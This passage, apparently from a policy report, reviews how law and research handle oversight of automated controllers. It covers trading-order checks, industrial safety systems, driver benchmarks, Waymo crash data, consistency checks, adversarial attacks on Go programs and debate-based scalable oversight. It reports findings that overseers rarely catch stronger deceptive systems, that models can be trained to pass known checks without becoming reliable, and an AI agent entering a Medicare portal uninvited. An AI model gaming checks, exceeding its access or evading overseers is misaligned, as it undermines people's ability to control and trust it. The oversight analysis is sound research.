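*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor can turn the article into a checklist, or run experiments to see whether oversight works in a particular setting. Experiments give better evidence but need people with expertise in user studies. The two methods could produce very different results. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, every tester could refuse the dangerous command, which would satisfy a checklist, but most did not refuse it.

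The Machinery Regulation requires less human judgement. For mobile machines that work without a driver, such as a robot carrying goods around a yard, it allows a remote supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine must send an alert when a danger needs attention. The machine must not be able to operate unless this supervisory function is active.

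Under these rules, a supervisor must recognise danger and use a small set of safe responses. People can do this much more reliably than they can judge whether the robot chose the best route, which the rules don't require. The job is still not easy, because the regulation requires "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, and one person may be watching several machines.

### Checking a command before execution

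The clearest legal duty to check automated commands comes from finance. US Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, has applied since 2011. A broker that gives customers or its own traders access to a market must have controls that automatically:

1. block an order that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit
2. reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, or that appear to be duplicates
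3. block orders that break rules applying before an order enters the market
4. restrict access to people and accounts that the broker has approved

Suppose a customer has a limit of $5 million and has already placed orders worth $4.9 million. A new order for $200,000 may be normal in size and price, but the broker's system must refuse it because the total would reach $5.1 million. The gate in Daejeon used the same kind of cumulative limit.

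The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" over the controls, with a narrow exception for some duties that another broker can take on. A customer with a fast trading program can't bypass these controls by promising to run its own. The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule leaves the limits to the broker's judgement, so a careless broker can formally comply with limits that stop very little.

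European rules, in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, go further in one respect. They require a trading firm's system to count how often it has repeated a strategy, switch itself off after a set number of repetitions, and stay off until a designated person turns it back on. This control targets the failure that ruined Knight Capital. But Knight failed the year after the American rule took effect, so legally requiring a control does not ensure that it works.

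A plant could copy much of this model, but a safety version of the rule would need to say what happens after a refusal. When a broker refuses an order, the result is usually a missed trade, but refusing a request for more cooling could cause an accident.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but lets providers choose the method, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. It contains no general duty to check each command.

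### Keeping the safeguard independent

Industrial safety standards have covered independence for decades. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Both are voluntary in themselves, but regulators such as Britain's HSE treat them as good practice, so an operator that doesn't follow them needs a convincing alternative.

The standards rate each safety function by how often it may fail when needed. A function at safety integrity level 1 must fail less than once in every 10 times it is needed. The limit falls to one in 100 at level 2, one in 1,000 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 4. These figures apply to functions needed no more than once a year.

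An agent can reduce this protection without touching the safety system. Suppose a level 2 shutdown function fails once in 200 demands, and the plant needs it once every ten years. The function should then fail when needed about once in 2,000 years. If a new agent runs the plant closer to its limits, so that the function is needed every year, that becomes once in 200 years. IEC 61511 requires plants to compare the actual rate of demands with the rate they assumed. This requirement may be one of the most useful for supervising an agent, because the comparison measures the agent's effect on the plant's safety without anyone having to understand its decisions.

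IEC 61511 also requires the safety system to be separate enough from ordinary control that a fault in one doesn't compromise the other. It lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for protection that runs in the ordinary control system. That limit applies to a gate for an agent's commands if it runs in that system, however well the gate did in tests.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists the use of AI to correct faults in a safety system as "not recommended" at safety integrity level 2 and above. That entry covers only one technique, so it provides little guidance on an AI controller whose commands pass through a conventional safeguard.

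ASTM F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in aircraft, describes the safeguard itself. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function (the fallback controller) to the level the hazard requires, while the complex function under supervision may be supported by weaker evidence. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more broadly. The standard gives engineers a common structure, but they still have to work out the recoverable set for their own aircraft.

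Aviation rules for machine learning are less settled. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued guidance in 2024 for AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and made a first formal proposal on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. SAE and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and approving machine learning in aviation products. In 2026, Grosvenor and colleagues described the standard as still in development and the European and American regulators' material as concept papers and roadmaps.

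The abstract of their paper claims that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires" the pattern their product follows, with an independent check on every important action. The body of the paper is more careful, saying that these sources differ in status and don't form one certification regime. They include a gap assessment by the US nuclear regulator and a proposed rule for very small reactors. The agreement among the sources is a good sign of where regulation is heading, but a developer cannot yet use it to get a learned flight controller certified.

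The Omnibus leaves this gap open. It adds the same paragraph to seven articles of the EU's civil aviation law, requiring the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes new aviation rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The aviation authorities keep their own certification system and can decide how to adapt those requirements.

It changes machinery law more, by moving machines out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and requiring the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the effect depends on what those additions contain. The regulation already has a strong rule on independence for autonomous mobile machines, whose control systems must perform the safety functions by themselves, even when a remote supervisor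 gives the orders.

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published guidance that applies similar thinking to AI in industrial plants, for example by advising against using language models for safety decisions. Operators face no penalty under the guidance if they ignore it.

### Duties by sector

| Sector and main rule | Record | Human intervention | Check on commands | Independent safeguard | Status in December 2026 |
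|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in the EU (AI Act) | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | Override and stop | No general duty | Optional backup or fail-safe plans | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Machines in the EU (Machinery Regulation) | Some software decisions for one year, software versions for five | Limited remote orders for autonomous mobile machines | Remote-controlled machines obey only intended control units | Autonomous mobile machines keep their own safety functions | Applies from 20 January 2027, AI additions due by August 2028 |
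| Driverless vehicles (UN Regulation No. 185) | On-board data storage | Depends on the vehicle | Safety case before approval | Fallback requirements | Adopted June 2026 |
| US securities trading (Rule 15c3-5) | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Supervisory procedures | Automatic check on every order | Broker controls the check | In force |
| Process plants (IEC 61511) | Demands on the safety system and its failures | Usually a manual shutdown | No general duty | Separate safety system | In use, voluntary in itself |
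| Aircraft (ASTM F3269) | Left to other rules | Left to other rules | Monitor watches the complex function | Verified recovery function | In use, voluntary in itself |

### Commands between organisations

Suppose a maintenance company's agent asks a chemical plant's agent to reduce the flow of cooling water, and the plant's agent passes the command to a controller. Each company could follow every rule that applies to its own machine without anyone checking whether the maintenance company's agent had the authority and information to make the request.

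Even if both agents were high-risk, the AI Act would cover little of this exchange. Each company would keep the logs it controls, but Article 26 doesn't require the companies to use matching identifiers or synchronised clocks. After a serious incident, the organisation using the AI must inform the system's provider and the authorities, but the article doesn't mention the owner of another machine that received a bad command.

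Article 25, as amended by the Omnibus, does create duties between companies. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or tool used in it must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. This would help a plant agent's developer get information about the language model inside the agent. But the maintenance company's agent is outside the plant's system and sends it a request while both are running.

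The Machinery Regulation better protects the machine receiving commands. Remote-controlled machinery must respond only to signals from the intended control units, and must stop if an expected validation signal doesn't arrive in time. These rules can block commands from other sources, but an intended control unit can still pass on a bad command from an agent further up the chain.

Rule 15c3-5 comes closest to a solution because it already governs commands between machines with different owners. When a customer's program sends an order, the broker must check it before it reaches the exchange, whoever wrote the program. No other rule in the table places an equivalent duty on an organisation that lets an outside agent command its physical equipment. Electricity grid operators have solved part of the problem. They send automatic signals to power stations they don't own, under technical codes and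 contracts that settle who must respond. But those arrangements are between known parties using agreed types of signal, and a language-model agent may send a request that nobody anticipated.

Specialists don't yet have a settled practice for lawmakers to adopt. Bengio and colleagues write that governance mechanisms for agents are "only just beginning to emerge", and that methods for systems of several agents and their supply chains are still being researched. They also find that no single actor can ensure an agent is reliable and secure, which makes it harder to decide whom a law should hold responsible.

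Companies that know each other can fill much of the gap by contract. The plant and the maintenance company could agree that the plant's gate makes the final decision, that every request carries a signed statement of authority, and that either side will report a suspected fault within an hour. A contract can't help when an agent arrives uninvited, as OpenAI's did at the Medicare portal. Australia's planned reporting law would require the AI company to disclose such an intrusion, but only after the agent had acted.

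## How can a machine be judged when it outperforms its human checkers?

Most of these laws assume somebody can recognise a bad command. That is hard when the commanding machine outperforms everyone available to check it, which is why Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. A command that surprises an expert may be a mistake or a better idea than the expert's own.

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played a strong move that looked like an error and, within four days, made several actual errors. It was playing a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Professional commentators suspected that its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, and AlphaGo itself estimated that a human would play it about one time in 10,000. The move was excellent, and AlphaGo won the game. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated as very unlikely. Several of AlphaGo's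 replies looked like errors and were, and it lost. A checker who judged the moves by how strange they looked could not have distinguished the excellent move from the errors.

### What it costs to refuse the unfamiliar

Suppose a controller issues 1,000 commands, and 900 match what an experienced operator would have chosen. Of the other 100, 80 are better and save $1,000 each, while 20 are worse and cost $10,000 each.

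| Treatment of the 100 unfamiliar commands | Better ones accepted | Worse ones accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 80 | 20 | $120,000 lost |
| Refuse all | 0 | 0 | No gain or loss |
| Use a check that passes 90% of the better ones and 25% of the worse ones | 72 | 5 | $22,000 gained |

An operator who refuses all of the machine's surprising decisions avoids the bad ones, but the plant then runs no better than it would with the operator in charge, and the owners lose the better judgement they paid for.

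If p is the probability that an unfamiliar command is better, G is the gain when it is and L is the loss when it isn't, accepting it pays on average when

p > L / (L + G)

Here the threshold is 10,000/11,000, or 91%, and only 80% of the unfamiliar commands are better. The owners can look for a check that gives a more accurate p for each command, or use a gate to limit L. If a gate kept the loss to $1,000, the threshold would fall to 50%, and accepting all 100 commands would gain $60,000. It is sensible to refuse every unfamiliar command if the possible loss is an explosion and nothing limits it.

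### A careful driver as the benchmark

Vehicle regulators ask whether a good human driver could have prevented a crash, rather than whether the machine chose the best action. UNECE, the United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules, applies this test in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane. The regulation uses a simulated "competent and careful human driver" to determine which dangerous situations are preventable, and the automated car must avoid a collision in those.

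When another car cuts in, the regulation's first driver model behaves as follows:

1. It notices the other car once that car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. It brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within 2 seconds.
5. It reaches full braking of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) after a further 0.6 seconds.

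Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 m/s and a car doing a steady 12 m/s moves into its lane ahead of it. The gap between them shrinks by 8 m every second until the automated car brakes.

| Stage | Time | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s | 3.2 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 6.0 m |
| Building up to full braking | 0.6 s | 4.3 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.75 s | 2.2 m |
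| Total | 2.5 s | 15.7 m |

If the gap is 20 m when the model detects the other car, the model avoids a collision with about 4 m to spare, so the automated car must avoid one too. If the gap is 14 m, the model hits the other car at a relative speed of about 5 m/s, and the crash counts as unpreventable.

But an automated car that starts braking after 0.3 seconds needs a gap of 8.9 m. It could easily avoid the crash at 14 m, yet if it failed to, the benchmark would still count the crash as unpreventable. UNECE acknowledges that the machine may be able to prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards. The benchmark therefore sets a minimum and doesn't measure whether the machine makes use of its faster reactions.

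The model also has to represent human drivers accurately. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested it on 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each case, another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each event and replaced the driver's braking with the model's response.

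The model braked in 34 of the 38 cases. In 27 of those it braked later than the real driver, and in three it crashed. Its delay is the same however fast the other car moves sideways, and all three crashes involved a car that moved across quickly. The regulation's second model, which predicts the paths of both cars, never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 cases, once for a car two lanes away.

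The sample is small, and two-thirds of the drivers were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were probably about average or slightly worse, so a model of a careful driver should have reacted sooner than they did. A regulator who used the first model could excuse a machine for crashes that ordinary people avoid. A regulator who used the second might demand more than any human could manage, which is unfair to manufacturers but safer for everyone else.

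### The British standard and the new UN rule

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is already the legal benchmark for judging people's driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. It is a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

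The government must turn the phrase into principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise. Its draft, described in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, covers vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. An examiner can observe all of this before anyone is hurt. For example, a car that passes a row of parked vans too fast is driving badly even if no child steps out. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the final version should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

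UN Regulation No. 185 will require fully driverless systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Britain proposed guidance asking manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard. The proposal would accept either a simulated driver or a description of good behaviour, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) shows. That flexibility is reasonable while the driver models are so poor, but it could let two manufacturers claim to meet the same standard after very different tests.

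### Waymo's record on the road

Once driverless cars are in service, people can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers without judging any single decision. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, did this in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The human crash rates come from police-reported crashes and state estimates of the distance people drive. According to the website Human Progress, the study found 96% fewer crashes with reported injuries at intersections, 92% fewer involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

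Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) gives the main results of a newer study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. This is stronger evidence than the company's own study because insurers have no obvious reason to favor Waymo.

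The human baseline is the weakest part of such comparisons. The IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Driving in San Francisco may be harder for the machine, and the cities may also differ in which crashes reach police records. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes over some distance and Waymo has 2.5, a reduction of 75%. If the police record only four of the human crashes while Waymo reports all of its own, the reduction appears to be 37.5%. Researchers can correct for missing reports, but the result then depends on their estimate of how many are missing, and too high an estimate would make the machine look safer than it is.

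Another objection, made in the Streetsblog headline, is that the average human driver is too low a standard. For injury crashes, the machine's margin is large enough to meet a higher one. If careful drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average, a machine with 81% fewer than average still has 62% fewer than the careful drivers. To do better than the machine, a careful driver would need less than a fifth of the average risk.

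There is much less evidence about deaths. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, nearly five times the distance in its peer-reviewed study. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

### What a good average can hide

Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance and a machine has 19. Five of the 19 might be crashes that any sober person would have avoided. The machine is still much safer on average, but the people hurt in those five crashes would have been safer with a sober human driver.

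In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. A person would probably have seen that the two trucks were moving together. As the second crash shows, every car with the same software can make the same mistake on the same day, unlike a population of human drivers. A fleet's record from before a software update is therefore weak evidence about how the cars will drive after it.

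A regulator can compare crash rates to learn whether a machine reduces harm overall, which matters a great deal in deciding whether to allow it. But the crashes have to happen first, and the comparison can't help a gate decide whether to allow the next command. Simulated drivers and behaviour tests can be used before harm occurs, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

### Checks that need no right answer

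A checker can sometimes show that a machine is wrong without knowing the right answer. Suppose a controller predicts a 3% chance that the pressure will pass 4 bar and a 5% chance that it will pass 4.5 bar. The pressure can't pass 4.5 bar without passing 4, so at least one of the predictions is wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. A consistency check has the form

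P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

where f is the machine, P is a relation between its inputs that people can verify, and Q is a relation that the correct answers must then satisfy. In the pressure example, P is that the second limit is higher than the first, and Q is that the second probability is no larger than the first.

Researchers tested consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and a beginner can check whether those ratings follow two rules. On a board without pawns or castling, the rating should stay the same when the board is rotated, because rotation doesn't change the game. The rating should also stay the same after a player makes the only legal move.

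| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could force checkmate. Stockfish, another leading engine that works differently, also contradicted itself on every type of check.

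Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced the number of consistency failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. A program that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions larger found up to nine times as many severe failures as testing random positions did.

This kind of check suits a gate because it works before the command takes effect and needs only a few extra runs of the controller. In a plant with two identical pumps, the gate could swap their readings and check whether the controller's commands swap too. If they don't, the test doesn't show which answer is wrong, but it is good reason to use the fallback controller. If the controller is a language model, the gate should first repeat the same question several times, since the answers may vary by chance.

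Passing the checks proves very little about whether a controller is reliable. A controller that always sets the valve to 60% open would pass any test that only compares its answers before and after a harmless change. Developers could also train a machine to pass the known checks without making it more reliable. Fluri and colleagues instructed the 2023 model GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. Serious contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of questions, but contradictions between reworded versions of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rise was only about five of 104 questions and may be chance, but there was no sign that the improvement had spread to reworded questions. Owners should therefore keep some of their checks secret from whoever trains the controller.

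### Strong programs that lose to weak players

Excellent average performance can hide a large weakness, as Go programs show. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program stronger than any human professional. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it generally played badly enough for human amateurs to beat it.

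Its main strategy was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger, which a competent amateur would have noticed, until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

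The weakness proved difficult to fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including training on the attacks themselves. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents defeated all three, mostly with other versions of the same trick.

Ordinary faults in a chemical plant should expose such weaknesses less often than a trained opponent does, because they aren't chosen to defeat the controller. But the plant may still enter a combination of conditions that the controller has never encountered, and the controller's record in normal operation is little guide to how it will respond. Before the controller enters service, engineers can look for these weaknesses in a simulator by training a second program to make it fail. Any failure they find is real, at least in the simulator, but if they find none, they may not have searched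 well enough.

### Answers that come with a proof

For some problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. Computer scientists use the term "certificate" for evidence a machine supplies that makes its answer easy to check.

A certificate can even show that an unfamiliar command is the best one available. Suppose a plant feeds two reactors and earns $300 for each tonne sent to the first and $200 for each tonne sent to the second. The shared pump can move 4 tonnes an hour, and the first reactor can take at most 3. The operator has always sent 2 tonnes an hour to each, which earns $1,000 an hour. The controller's new command would send 3 tonnes to the first and 1 to the second, which would earn $1,100.

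If x and y are the two flows, the hourly earnings are

300x + 200y = 200(x + y) + 100x ≤ 200 × 4 + 100 × 3 = 1,100

No permitted choice can earn more than $1,100. The controller only has to supply the multipliers 200 and 100, and the operator can check the rest without knowing how the controller found the answer. The same method works for problems with thousands of flows, where no operator could find the best answer without help.

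Certificates can save even more work in mathematics. Suppose an AI system writes 720 mathematical papers, and half of them come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. A single referee who spent a week on each paper would need almost 14 years to read them all. For the papers with Lean proofs, readers have to trust the checking program and confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, but they don't have to trust the AI system. The other half could contain errors that nobody finds until a referee reads the papers.

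Few physical decisions come with a complete certificate. The reactor proof assumes that the pump moves 4 tonnes an hour and that the prices are right. If the pump is worn and moves only 3.5, the proof is still valid but doesn't describe the actual plant. Lean can check a theorem about numbers without sensors because the theorem doesn't depend on the condition of a pump. Many decisions also involve aims that nobody has written down exactly, such as how much wear on a compressor is worth an hour's extra output.

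A partial certificate is often enough. Even if a controller cannot prove that its command is the best, a gate can prove, within its model of the machine, that the fallback controller could recover from the result. This limits L, the loss if the command turns out to be worse. The owners can then try an unfamiliar command and measure whether it helps, without having to judge it in advance. This seems the most practical way to benefit from a machine's better commands, as long as the sensors and the fallback are good.

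### Helping a weaker judge with debate

When a decision has no certificate, another machine may help a person judge it. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each system tries to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's errors.

Suppose one system proposes opening a transfer valve and the other predicts that this would overfill a tank. The first reports that the tank has room for 6 m³, and the second reports only 2 m³. The judge may not understand the whole plan but can read the level gauge. The method works if the systems can keep narrowing their disagreement until it is about something the judge can check.

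In a debate, a dishonest system can build an argument from hundreds of plausible steps, one of which is wrong, so that the honest system knows the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers debating rules meant to remove this advantage, with a proof that they work under certain assumptions. It is less clear how often real arguments satisfy those assumptions.

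In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens between an overseer and the system it checks. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or overrule a stronger opponent. They rated the models as chess players are rated, on a scale where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in 11. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger, given the best arrangement of intermediate overseers.

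| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding the hidden deceiver | 13.5% |
| Finding a weakness hidden in computer code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further as the systems being overseen get stronger. Debate did best, but if the judge is choosing between two answers, 51.7% is barely better than chance. These are simple games, and the percentages come from curves fitted to the results, so they don't predict how well people would oversee a plant. Still, they give reason not to assume that an overseer who copes with today's controller will cope with the next one. The type of task also seems to matter, so designers can help overseers by choosing forms of decision that are easier to check.

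Experiments with people have had mixed results. In *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Recchia and colleagues told participants that an AI system was right most of the time and tested simple ways to help them judge its answers. None gave an overall advantage. In one study, arguments for both sides helped people when the system was wrong, which is when a safety check matters most. In another, people who researched the questions online became more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that its participants had probably benefited from knowing things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

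Debate can happen before a command takes effect if the plant can wait several minutes, so it could suit a maintenance plan or a major change of setpoint. It can't help a car that has half a second to brake. Two systems trained on similar text may also share a false belief, which debate can't correct because neither system would dispute it.

### Teaching the checker what the machine knows

The other approach is to improve the human judge. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Their method had four stages:

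1. They looked for patterns of activity inside AlphaZero's network that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from the weaker ones it had considered.
2. They kept the patterns that another program could learn from examples, on the theory that people might be able to learn them too.
3. They removed patterns that were already common in human games.
4. They chose chess positions that illustrated each remaining pattern and used them to teach four leading grandmasters.

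The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in some of the positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first ones.

With only four participants, practice or chance may explain some of the improvement, but the results suggest that very good human players can learn at least part of a superhuman machine's knowledge. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides broader evidence from Go, using more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. Move quality improved markedly after programs began to beat champions, and players also made more moves that nobody had tried before.

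A plant's owners could use the same approach before a controller enters service. Operators might learn, for example, that the controller lowers the feed rate early because a certain pattern of temperatures usually comes before a blockage. A sudden cut in the feed after that pattern would then no longer puzzle them, while a cut without it would deserve a closer look. Such training can leave operators with fewer good commands that they have to judge without help.

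It can also teach people to repeat the machine's mistakes. The grandmasters' score measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is nearly always a good guide in chess. But Leela, which is also superhuman, recommended a rook move that lost by force, and a grandmaster trained to agree with Leela might have approved it. Operators should therefore learn from cases where later measurements showed whether the command worked, including cases where the machine was wrong.

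Operators also have to keep practising. Bainbridge pointed out that people learn to control a process only through use and feedback, and lose that knowledge when they stop using it. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on skills from when they ran it by hand, but their successors never had those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Her operators had to learn a process that people already understood, while those who supervise a superhuman controller also have to learn from the controller itself, and start again whenever its developers retrain it.
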